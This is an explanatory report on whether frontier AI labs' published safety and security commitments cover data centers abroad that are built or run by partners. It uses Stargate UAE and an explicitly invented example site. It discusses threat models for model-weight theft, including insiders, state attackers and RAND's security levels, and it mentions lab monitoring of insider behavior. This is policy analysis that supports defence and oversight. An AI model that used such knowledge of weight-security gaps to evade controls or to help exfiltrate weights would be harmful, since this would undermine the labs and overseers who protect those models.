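# Frontier AI labs' safety commitments at partner-operated data centers abroad

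## How overseas partner sites work and what labs have promised

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Their models run in data centers, buildings full of specialized chips, and a large one can draw as much electricity as a city. Labs have long rented some of their computing capacity from cloud companies. More recently, they have also signed agreements for sites abroad that a local partner builds, owns or runs. A partner-operated site is a data center where a company other than the lab controls at least one of the building, the chips or the operation of the machines. The host state is the country where the site stands, and the home state is the lab's own country.

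The same labs have published promises about securing their models, reporting incidents and testing for danger. Only the labs made these promises, but at a partner-operated site other companies control some of the access and, in a few cases, hold the actual keys. Anyone judging whether a promise is kept there has to work out who controls what.

### Model weights and why a theft is permanent

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, treats the weights as the thing most worth protecting because they are the product of everything a lab spends on data, chips and research. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs but still needs chips to run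 the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that determines how the weights are used. RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Running a model is cheap compared with training it. RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of text), or about 750 English words.

A lab can't revoke stolen weights as it would a stolen password, because the copy works without ever contacting the lab. The lab's filters, usage monitoring and account bans are mostly in software around the model, and the thief leaves that software behind. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, pointing to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

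A lab has a little more leverage over a thief if the stolen model is large. The US telecommunications agency NTIA observes that large, heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, which makes legal tools such as takedown requests more useful. But these requests are of little use against a government with its own data centers, and a lab with a state-linked partner has to take the risk of theft by a government seriously.

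### Training a model and serving it

Labs use data centers for training and for serving, which engineers call inference. Training produces the model's weights. Thousands of chips work on a single task for weeks or months, adjusting the weights and saving copies along the way, with no customer waiting for an answer. In serving, the lab's software loads the finished weights into the memory of a group of chips, which compute replies to users' questions one token at a time. Each group can handle a limited number of users, so a busy site keeps many copies of the weights loaded at once.

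Serving a model benefits from being near users, because replies arrive faster and bandwidth costs less. Training depends far less on location, according to *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, an August 2026 scoping paper from Brookings, the Washington think tank.

Brookings also considers the security risks greatest at sites that develop frontier models, and it counts inference for research as development work. That is reasonable, since development sites accumulate training data, code and unfinished models. But sites that serve models to users are less safe from weight theft than this distinction suggests, because they must hold the finished weights and stay online. RAND notes that the need for constant availability limits how far a lab can isolate a model from the outside world.

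### The layers of control

A data center is easier to assess as a stack of layers, each of which can have a different controller:

1. Land and power. The controller can cut the site off or deny entry to the whole compound.
2. The building, with its cooling, doors, cameras and guards. The controller decides who physically gets near the machines.
3. The chips and the servers around them. The owner can sell them, pledge them to a lender or reclaim them when a lease ends.
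4. Machine operation. Here staff install software, replace failed parts and hold administrator rights. The company that employs them is the operator, and it may be neither the owner nor the lab.
5. The lab's own software, including the weights, the code that serves them and the filters on what users can ask.

Labs normally keep the fifth layer, while arrangements for the first four vary. Readers can rarely tell from a press release that names a site's "partner" which of those four the partner has.

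Different governments can also have jurisdiction over different layers of a data center. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, notes that a government claiming jurisdiction over a data center does not necessarily gain control of the infrastructure or the data in it. The host state's claim rests on territory. A second state can have a claim through nationality, because it can give orders to its own companies wherever their machines are, and the review calls operators jurisdictional "hooks" for this reason. If a data center has an Emirati landlord and an American operator, both governments have a claim to jurisdiction, each at a different layer.

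### Stargate UAE

The most prominent real case is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, the first site outside the United States in OpenAI's Stargate infrastructure program. The joint announcement on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), says the cluster will reach 1 gigawatt inside a 5-gigawatt campus of 10 square miles. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, will build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle, an American cloud and database company, will operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco the networking and network security. SoftBank, the Japanese investor, is a partner with no stated task. The announcement mentions low-latency inference, and OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes reaching people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. Both suggest that running models for users is a main purpose, though neither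 rules out training.

G42 has several roles. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as leading the consortium. Its arms include Khazna, which runs data center buildings, and Core42, which runs a chip cloud (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, 2025). G42 is Khazna's majority shareholder, and MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders* reports that the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the American private equity firm Silver Lake hold minority stakes.

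Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times. He also chairs the company. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* lists Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, among the directors and calls Microsoft a minority shareholder. Sheikh Tahnoun's roles do not show that anyone intends to misuse Stargate UAE, but they do mean that a lab there cannot treat the partner and the host state as separate parties when it lists who might want its weights.

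Ownership of the chips is less certain. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's data center directory, lists the owner as "G42 (likely)" and the user as OpenAI. According to the same entry, G42, Oracle or both may be the buyers under the reported export agreements, so the attribution to G42 is an inference and may be wrong for some of the chips.

The phrase "operated by OpenAI and Oracle" does not specify how the two companies divide the work or who employs the technicians who replace failed drives. The announcement quotes Oracle's Larry Ellison on pairing Oracle's cloud with "sovereign infrastructure", which suggests that Oracle runs the machines and OpenAI runs the software on them. That is not enough to support a security promise, so an assessor would want to see the staffing plan.

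The Straits Times puts the cost of the 1-gigawatt cluster at $30 billion. Epoch AI projects a cost of $37.9 billion and computing power equal to about 2 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick, by early 2028. For the first 200 megawatts, it estimates a cost of $7.6 billion and computing power equal to 253,000 H100s.

Those first 200 megawatts have been built but were not yet in service in early December 2026. In December 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) reported an expected finish between July and September, but that date slipped by a few months. On 8 December 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that two buildings were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the facility is now entering commissioning, when engineers test power, cooling and equipment before handing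 over a site for regular use. An earlier and weaker report, Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*, relays a UAE statement that a first batch of advanced chips has arrived.

The timeline in Epoch AI's directory marks both buildings "operational" on 1 December 2026, but the entry is a projection, and the latest satellite image behind it dates from November 2025. Officials are reconsidering the layout of the rest of the campus after Iranian strikes on data centers in the region.

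### Other arrangements

Stargate UAE is one pattern among several, and the others distribute the layers differently.

| Layer | Stargate UAE | US cloud company's own region | Lab renting from a local firm | Local licensee of a foreign cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | G42-led campus | Local suppliers | Local firm and suppliers | Licensee and suppliers |
| Building | G42, through Khazna | Cloud company or a local landlord | Local firm or its landlord | Licensee or its landlord |
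| Chips | Probably G42 | Cloud company | Usually the local firm | Usually the licensee |
| Machine operation | OpenAI and Oracle, as announced | Cloud company | Local firm, sometimes with the lab | Licensee |
| Model software | OpenAI | Lab, or cloud company under license | Lab | Lab, if it offers a model there at all |

The most familiar case is a US cloud company's own region abroad. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, has its own data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. The site is on the host state's territory, but the operator is the same US company the lab already deals with at home, using its own staff and procedures. The building may still belong to someone else, though. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026) describes a 200-megawatt Microsoft expansion in the UAE that G42's Khazna is to deliver, so Microsoft and OpenAI may have the same landlord but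 different operating arrangements.

A lab can also rent directly from a local firm. In July 2025 OpenAI announced such a plan for Narvik, Norway, where the British cloud company Nscale and the Norwegian group Aker were to own the site and OpenAI would buy computing power from it. Norway is a NATO member whose courts American companies trust, which lowers the legal risk. But the administrator rights in a deal like this may still belong to a young company with a shorter security record than Microsoft's or Amazon's.

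A lab has the least control where a local licensee runs a foreign company's cloud. In mainland China, 21Vianet operates Microsoft's Azure cloud and Sinnet operates the AWS region in Beijing. The American companies supply the brand and software, but the Chinese operators sign the contracts with customers and their staff handle the machines. A lab that placed model weights in such a region would rely on a company with which it might have no contract.

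### Why labs build abroad

Brookings gives several reasons why labs build data centers abroad. In the United States, connecting a large site to the grid can take years in some areas. Permits and environmental reviews add delay, key components and skilled builders are scarce, and local opposition has already led to county-level moratoriums. Other governments offer plentiful energy, quicker permits and subsidies. Labs also want to serve users from nearby.

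The severity of the US power shortage is debatable. Patel and colleagues write that American data center grids are reaching their physical limits and present the Gulf as the relief. Brookings is more careful, noting that the United States is still among the fastest countries at getting power to a site, and that developers there are avoiding the wait for a grid connection by building power plants beside their data centers. If Brookings is right, labs go abroad at least partly by choice, so they can bargain over security terms.

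Investment from host countries may matter as much as the electricity they supply. Brookings notes that Gulf investors have used sovereign wealth to invest in AI infrastructure. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that OpenAI signed a series of agreements in Abu Dhabi in the fall of 2026, while regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. It is hard for a lab to confront a host over a security lapse when the host is also its landlord, customer and investor.

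The Brookings paper sorts the dangers into four risks:

- Compromise means theft of weights or other secrets, sabotage, or covert access that lets an outsider watch or manipulate the models.
- Jurisdiction means that local law may let the host state compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. The paper applies this to close allies too.
- Dependency builds up as expensive, immovable sites give the host state leverage over decisions in Washington or at the lab.
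- Physical vulnerability covers attack on the site itself, which no agreement with the host state can rule out.

Different layers carry different risks. A lab could in principle reduce the risk of compromise by changing the operator or adding technical protections, but neither step would reduce physical vulnerability, which depends on the site's location. Brookings says that none of the four risks necessarily makes foreign hosting unacceptable and that their severity depends on the operator, the workload and the host. It leaves estimates of their likelihood to later papers in a nine-month project, which has funding from Google's charitable arm. The four risks are useful as a checklist but not as a basis for calling a particular site safe or unsafe.

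### Three kinds of promise

Labs set out many of their commitments in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and which protections it then applies. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Other commitments appear in agreements with governments, laws the labs must follow, and the labs' own announcements.

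A security promise covers theft of the model and tampering with it. Typically, the lab commits to a set of protections once a model reaches some level of dangerous ability. At a partner-operated site, many of those protections, such as doors, cameras, firmware and staff vetting, belong to someone other than the lab.

Under an incident-reporting promise, a lab must tell a government or the public when something has gone wrong. The lab can report only what it knows, so if an employee of the operator or the landlord is the first to notice a breach, the lab depends on that person's employer to pass the news on quickly and in full.

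Evaluation promises commit labs to testing models for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, sometimes with outside experts. A lab can test a model at home before sending it anywhere, so these promises appear to depend least on the partner. The results apply only to the model and safeguards the lab tested, so someone still has to confirm that the foreign site is running the same ones.

### RAND's five security levels

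RAND's 2024 report introduced a common scale for security promises. Its levels, SL1 to SL5, are based on the strongest attacker the protections should stop, with higher levels for more capable attackers. RAND gives a rough description of one attack operation for each level.

| Level | Attacker the protections should stop | Rough upper size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
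| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber agencies in their standard operations | 100 people with varied skills, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 leading specialists, several years, $1 billion |

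An insider is a person with legitimate access to systems or premises, and whether a partner's employees count as insiders matters a good deal for SL3. *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes SL5 more plainly, as the level where the defender is the priority target of a nation state's hackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites RAND's report alongside American rules for rooms that hold classified material and for shielding against stray radio emissions, which gives some idea of what the top level would require of a building. RAND has since extended the five-level scale to research secrets, which are harder to protect because people also carry them in memory.

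To set the levels, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and military takeover, and asked experts to rate how feasible each was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then generally assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the matching attack. The 32 experts RAND interviewed agreed far more about the three weaker classes of attacker than about the two strongest.

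That disagreement concerns the part of the scale that matters most for a foreign site. A second difficulty is that RAND wrote for labs protecting their own systems, and most of its analysis of state attackers assumes that a foreign government is stealing in secret. RAND warns that organizations will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. The warning is about a lab's home country, but it applies at least as strongly to a host state that controls the site's landlord. Security measures that meet SL4 in Virginia may not meet it at a site where the potential attacker employs the guards.

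### The example site (invented)

Real sites keep their contracts and floor plans private, so the worked examples from here on use one invented data center, the example site. No such place exists. It has these features:

- It draws 200 megawatts and stands in an unnamed host state.
- A state-linked partner owns the building and the chips.
- A US cloud company runs the machines, which makes it the operator.
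- One lab is the only tenant and uses the site to serve a model to users.
- The model's weights file is 2 terabytes.
- The site serves 10 million output tokens per second.

The example site is modeled on Stargate UAE but is simpler, with a single operator and clear ownership of the chips. The file size fits Patel and colleagues' remark that finished weights take up only a few terabytes.

Ten million tokens per second is about 7.5 million English words per second. If each user's reply arrives at 50 tokens per second, the site is generating 200,000 replies at any moment, so the lab cannot simply close the site's outside connection when something looks odd. A chip of the kind Nvidia supplies for Stargate UAE has roughly 288 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of a 2-terabyte weights file needs at least seven chips. With tens of thousands of chips on site, the machines could be holding thousands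 of complete copies at once, all on hardware that belongs to the partner.

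## Reading safety frameworks for whether they cover a partner's site

A lab's safety framework is the first document to check, and most of it concerns models and tests. Whether it also covers a foreign data center usually depends on a few clauses, some of them in footnotes and appendices. Five questions help to find them:

1. Does the text attach to a model or to a place? A duty attached to the model follows the weights abroad. A duty attached to the lab's own offices, accounts or cloud may stop at the partner's gate.
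2. Does it name third-party sites? If the lab has to explain how its standard holds on a partner's premises, an assessor can ask to see the explanation.
3. Which attackers does the lab promise to stop? The list needs comparing with the people who could attack this particular site, starting with the partner and the host state.
4. Is the passage a commitment or a goal? "We will" and "a developer should" can sit side by side in the same table.
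5. Who checks? A reviewer who only reads the lab's report learns only what the lab knows about the site.

A framework's version matters as much as its wording, because a clause that people still quote may no longer be in force. Anthropic's framework has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

### Anthropic's lost clause on partner environments

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), set out standards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 standard had two parts, one on misuse of the model and one on theft of its weights. Both ended with a criterion headed "Third-party environments", which required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the rest of the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards.

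This only required Anthropic to document its protections in a Safeguards Report, but the report led to a decision with consequences. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, decided whether the company met the standard, and they had to reapprove the protections at least once a year. If Anthropic fell short and interim measures could not fill the gap, it promised to replace the model with a less capable one or, for a security failure, to delete the weights. An assessor could have asked for the report's passage on a given partner's site and, if Anthropic could not provide one, treated that as a failure to meet the standard.

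Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no such clause. This version took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December 2026. Anthropic probably removed the clause in February 2026 with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, since the change notes for the four later versions do not mention removing it.

Anthropic's policy still gives partner sites some indirect coverage. The Responsible Scaling Officer must review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, though it now contains less about partners to check them against. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the protections on each covered model and how well they work. These reports cover all publicly deployed models wherever they run, so a report that left out a large partner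 site would be incomplete. Anthropic must keep to the protections it has described or report any change.

Anthropic also promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, but this is too weak a basis for concluding that it must still explain in writing how a partner's site complies. That duty was part of the ASL-3 standard, so the argument is worth raising with Anthropic. However, the policy describes the protections as filters on the model's inputs and outputs, access controls, testing and security controls, and a written explanation is not obviously a "protection". Anthropic also reserves the right to change the specifics.

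The missing clause affects a large part of Anthropic's business. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed its main ASL-3 models as available through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure, as well as directly. It also listed Claude Gov, a version for national security customers on Amazon's classified clouds, where Anthropic did not monitor usage. The old clause would have required Anthropic to explain that sort of difference in safeguards.

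### Who falls outside the ASL-3 promise

Under ASL-3, Anthropic aims to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal model weights. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, these attackers included hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programs that attack broadly without choosing a target. Anthropic excluded state programs that target it specifically, whether with new attack techniques or by compromising an insider, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. The February 2026 Risk Report repeats these exclusions.

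At the example site, the promise would cover a criminal gang that broke into the network. It would not cover the host state's intelligence service if that service used the state-linked partner to reach the weights, because that would be a state program with a chosen target. The US cloud company's administrators are a harder case because people disagree about whether a partner's staff count as insiders. Anthropic excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. If a partner's staff count as insiders, the exclusion would apply to an administrator of the serving machines.

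Anthropic's reasons for these exclusions have changed. In 2025 it argued that it did not need to stop state attackers because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not make state programs much more dangerous. It also argued that too few employees were capable of theft to affect the risk much. By February 2026 it was also writing that defending against nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders required security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". An assessor should give that admission more weight than the earlier reasoning. The argument that few insiders are capable of theft is also weaker abroad, where two or three other companies may employ people with access.

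The ten notable security controls in the same report mostly govern Anthropic's own staff, accounts and networks. For example, a second employee must approve access to weights, and only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to the systems that hold them. Anthropic names physical attack as one of six routes it considers, but none of the ten controls concerns doors, guards or hardware repairs. Anthropic may have such controls without listing them, but the list gives no grounds for assuming that they exist at a partner's site.

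### Company plans and industry recommendations

In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The main table lists dangerous capabilities in the first column, Anthropic's own plans in the second, and its recommendations for every frontier developer in the third.

RAND's SL4, the level aimed at state cyber agencies, appears only in the recommendations. Anthropic recommends security roughly at that level for two kinds of AI:

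- Models that could stand in for the few experts able to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers.
- AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research, including AI research itself. Here Anthropic plans security research, logging, alignment testing and published reports.

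Anthropic writes of the recommendations as a whole that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It puts its detailed security projects in a separate roadmap and describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes SL4 and coverage of insiders up to the chief executive only as recommendations. In the month of the version 3 rewrite, Anthropic was still excluding sophisticated insiders from ASL-3. Even attentive readers can give the recommendations too much credit. For example, thezvi welcomed the rewrite in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* for including both measures.

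The SL4 recommendation for automated research also has a qualification that could matter at a partner-operated site. Anthropic would set security against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, so members of the regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. If a host state's AI companies joined such a regime, a lab could cite this wording to justify weaker security against the partner operating its site.

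### What the November threshold statement changes

Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for automated research in a 10 November 2026 amendment to its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the successive filings and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

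The threshold can be met in two ways, and the one that fits this statement is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automated research. A doubled pace means two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain, so a doubled pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

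Reasonable people can disagree about when that happened. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw the private version of Anthropic's report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed. If a contract tied extra security at a foreign site to this threshold, the parties could have disputed whether that security was required during a period of almost four months.

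Under version 2.2, the closest equivalent threshold called for at least the ASL-4 security standard, meant to protect weights from state-level thieves. Version 3.4 does not require Anthropic to reach that level. Anthropic's statement in the S-1 triggers its company plan but leaves SL4 as a recommendation. Its policy therefore does not require it to raise a foreign site to SL4 or to keep its models away from a site that falls short.

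The part of the plan Anthropic calls "eyes on everything" may not cover such a site. It means logging all critical AI development activity and using AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders. Anthropic applies it to "internal AI development", which would presumably include a foreign site that ran research experiments but might not include the example site, which only serves users.

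An assessor can still use the statement. Anthropic must discuss in each Risk Report whether it has crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the corresponding recommended standards. The last report came out in August 2026, so the next is due by February 2027. A host government, a large customer or an outside reviewer could ask Anthropic to answer separately for partner-operated sites.

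It is unclear whether outside review is now compulsory. The company plan for this threshold includes it, but the detailed rules make it automatic only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold. In other cases, Anthropic must arrange a review, public or private, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it regularly briefs on risk, asks for one. Zinner notes that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the filing, Anthropic did not consider that model to have crossed the threshold. On a strict reading, the automatic duty may not have started. Whether the review is automatic or requested, the reviewer gets the report and may ask questions but has no right to visit a data center. A separate review, roughly once a year, covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

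Version 2.2 had stronger provisions for checking security. It called for plans to audit a sample of the security controls in operation and to bring in expert testers. Version 3.4 keeps a channel for Anthropic's staff to report breaches of the policy, but at the example site, the people most likely to notice a breach work for the partner or the cloud company.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

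METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with a published framework. The descriptions below cover the 2025 versions, and any later revision needs to be checked in the same way. None of the six companies' frameworks has a clear equivalent of Anthropic's old clause on partner environments.

**OpenAI.** Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards and security controls before it deploys a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

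Version 2 does not define the security standard for a Critical model, but it commits OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified one. If a model has a Critical cyber rating, a reader would therefore need to see the standard that OpenAI wrote to meet this condition and evidence that it is met where G42 or another partner controls the building, because the rating alone is not evidence that the standard exists or is met there. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards.

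Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the easiest to compare with a site's security because it uses RAND's security level (SL) scale. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that give serious help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, rising to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. SL2 is designed to stop opportunistic hackers, so it offers little assurance at a site with a state-linked landlord. Google DeepMind also treats the protections as something the whole field needs to adopt, and says its own adoption may depend on whether others follow.

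In its August 2025 framework, xAI describes its security as sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. That standard does not cover theft by the host state. Meta's framework limits who can access its more dangerous unreleased models. At the most dangerous level, it calls for stopping development and protecting against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. At a foreign site, the partner's refusal to allow a security control might count as a practical limit.

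Microsoft and Amazon both develop models and run data centers for other labs. Their frameworks cover the models they develop, so a lab that rents from either company cannot treat that company's framework as a promise to protect the lab's own weights. Microsoft promises that its high-risk models will have protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders, close to SL3, but leaves much of the security for critical-risk models to future work. Amazon's framework is the most closely tied to particular facilities, because it describes the protections of its own AWS cloud, including the custom Nitro hardware that isolates customers' workloads. That description is useful for an AWS region abroad, but it would not apply to a partner's machines that lack the same hardware.

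### What the partners have published

G42 published a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025 and is on METR's list. The framework has graded security levels and a governance board, which is more than most data center landlords can offer. But it is about G42's conduct as an AI developer, and the risks from G42's own models differ from the risk that someone on a G42 campus copies OpenAI's models. Before giving the framework any weight at Stargate UAE, an assessor would want a written statement from G42 that the security levels also apply to tenants' models and to the staff of Khazna, G42's data center arm.

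METR's list includes neither Oracle nor Humain, a Saudi state-backed company that builds data centers and develops AI. Oracle's absence is unsurprising because such frameworks are for companies that develop frontier models, and Oracle's role at Stargate UAE is to run infrastructure. But Oracle has some of the most sensitive access and no published framework of this kind, so the assessor has to rely on its contract with the lab and on security audits of its cloud.

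A partner that wanted to write its own safety framework could start from METR's (2025) public-domain example, which draws mainly on the European Union's code for AI developers. The example was written for a developer, so a landlord or operator would have to add the parts about other companies' model weights.

### Seoul, Brussels and California

Several governments have drawn up their own texts, and these sometimes come closer to the data center than the labs' frameworks do.

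At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, xAI and G42. Oracle did not sign, and Humain did not yet exist. The signatories agreed to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insider threats to protect unreleased model weights. The commitments don't set a level of protection or mention partner sites, and nobody is responsible for inspecting the results. They are still useful in a negotiation with G42, because by signing it accepted that insiders are a threat to weights.

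The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is much more specific. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models on the EU market. A company that signs must name the attackers it intends to stop, including at least outsiders not backed by a state and insiders. It must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure behind it. The detailed measures include:

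- a register of every device and location that holds the weights
- limits on who can enter data centers, with inspections for unauthorized people and equipment
- background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access to the weights

Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same aims.

These measures also apply outside the EU. If a lab offers the same model in Europe and serves it from Abu Dhabi, the Abu Dhabi copies should be on the register, and the partner's contractors may need background checks. Signatories send their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office, which has official powers. The code still has gaps. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The code's minimum list of attackers also lets a signatory leave state attackers out of its security goal if it can justify doing so.

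Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and maintains a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements, including SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Anthropic says this framework covers how it protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. An assessor who reads only the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy could miss the text that a regulator would use.

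### Why labs keep the wording flexible

Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if one developer paused development to improve its protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose influence. It also found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, because nobody can yet specify which tests and defenses those models will need. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to increase transparency and accountability, with published goals and regular reports.

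Critics reply that a company can soften such a promise just as it becomes difficult to keep. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's original commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The timing of two later changes supports the criticism. Anthropic widened the exclusion of insiders on 14 May 2025, the same month it first applied ASL-3, and called the change a minor revision to a footnote. It moved state-level security from a requirement to a recommendation less than nine months before announcing that it had met the matching threshold. Anthropic did publish each new version with a list of changes, and it gave reasons for the insider change. However, a partner contract that refers only to "the lab's safety policy" would have become weaker with each of these changes.

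The competition argument is a serious objection to promising a pause, but it does much less to explain why Anthropic no longer has to document how its models stay protected at a partner's site. Writing that documentation would not slow a lab down much, and the old clause contained no rigid list of controls. The simplest explanation is that the clause disappeared along with the format it belonged to. Anthropic could restore it without reopening the argument about pauses. Until then, a customer or host that wants the same assurance should ask for it in a contract.

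The table sets the texts against the five questions. "No clear duty" means that the text has no clear equivalent of Anthropic's old clause.

| Text | Model or place? | Third-party sites? | Attackers covered | Commitment or goal? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic v2.2 (replaced) | Model | Yes, Anthropic had to document compliance | Most non-state attackers, basic insiders, untargeted state attacks | Commitment, with restrictions if unmet | Company leaders, planned audits and outside testers |
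| Anthropic v3.4 | Model | No; contract review only | Same for ASL-3; SL4 recommended for some models | ASL-3 a commitment, SL4 a recommendation | Outside reviewers of reports in some cases; yearly procedural review |
| OpenAI v2 | Model | No clear duty | No fixed class | Commitment, adjustable if rivals act differently | Company, with outside security audits |
| Google DeepMind v3.0 | Model | No clear duty | SL2 to SL4, by capability | Mostly recommendation | Mainly the company |
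| xAI, 2025 | Model | No clear duty | Motivated non-state actors | Description of current security | Mainly the company |
| Meta, 2025 | Model | No clear duty | No fixed class | Commitment, limited by what is practicable | Mainly the company |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Model | No clear duty | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | Commitment; critical level unfinished | Mainly the company |
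| Amazon, 2025 | Model, within AWS | No clear duty | No fixed class | Commitment | Mainly the company |
| G42, 2025 | G42's own models | No clear duty to tenants | Graded by security level | Commitment | Mainly G42 |
| Seoul commitments | Company | No | Cyberattackers and insiders, no level set | Voluntary commitment | Nobody assigned |
| EU Code | Model and infrastructure | Covers every location that holds weights | At least non-state outsiders and insiders | Commitment for signatories | EU AI Office |

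## Finding out who at the partner can reach the model

Under ASL-3, whether Anthropic promises to stop someone from stealing the model depends partly on what access that person already has. To apply that promise to a foreign site, an assessor needs to know who can reach the machines, who employs those people and who gives them orders. The lab may well not have this information for anyone but its own staff, because the partner keeps the entry records, the operator keeps the administrator accounts, and subcontractors hire people the lab has never heard of.

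### Building the list

The layers of control are a good place to start, since each layer has its own staff. Those people can have access in several ways:

- Physical access means being able to get near the machines. Guards, cleaners, cooling engineers and the technicians who replace failed parts all have some.
- Administrative access means being able to log in and change how the machines run. System administrators and network engineers have it, often from another country.
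- Supply-chain access belongs to people who make or update something the site later installs, such as firmware, the low-level software built into chips and drives. They may never visit.

Executives often have no access of their own, but they can tell someone else to open a door or an account. Host-state officials may be able to give orders to the executives or directly to the staff. Both groups belong on the list, with a note of whom they can direct.

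Organization charts are weak evidence of who can reach the model. An assessor should ask for the door system's record of everyone who entered the machine halls in the past three months, a list of current administrator accounts, and the staffing contracts. Any person who appears in one record but not the others needs an explanation. Badge-office clerks and the people who run the login system are easy to overlook, although they can give access to anyone, including themselves. Remote engineers who never log in but send commands for someone else to type are also easy to overlook.

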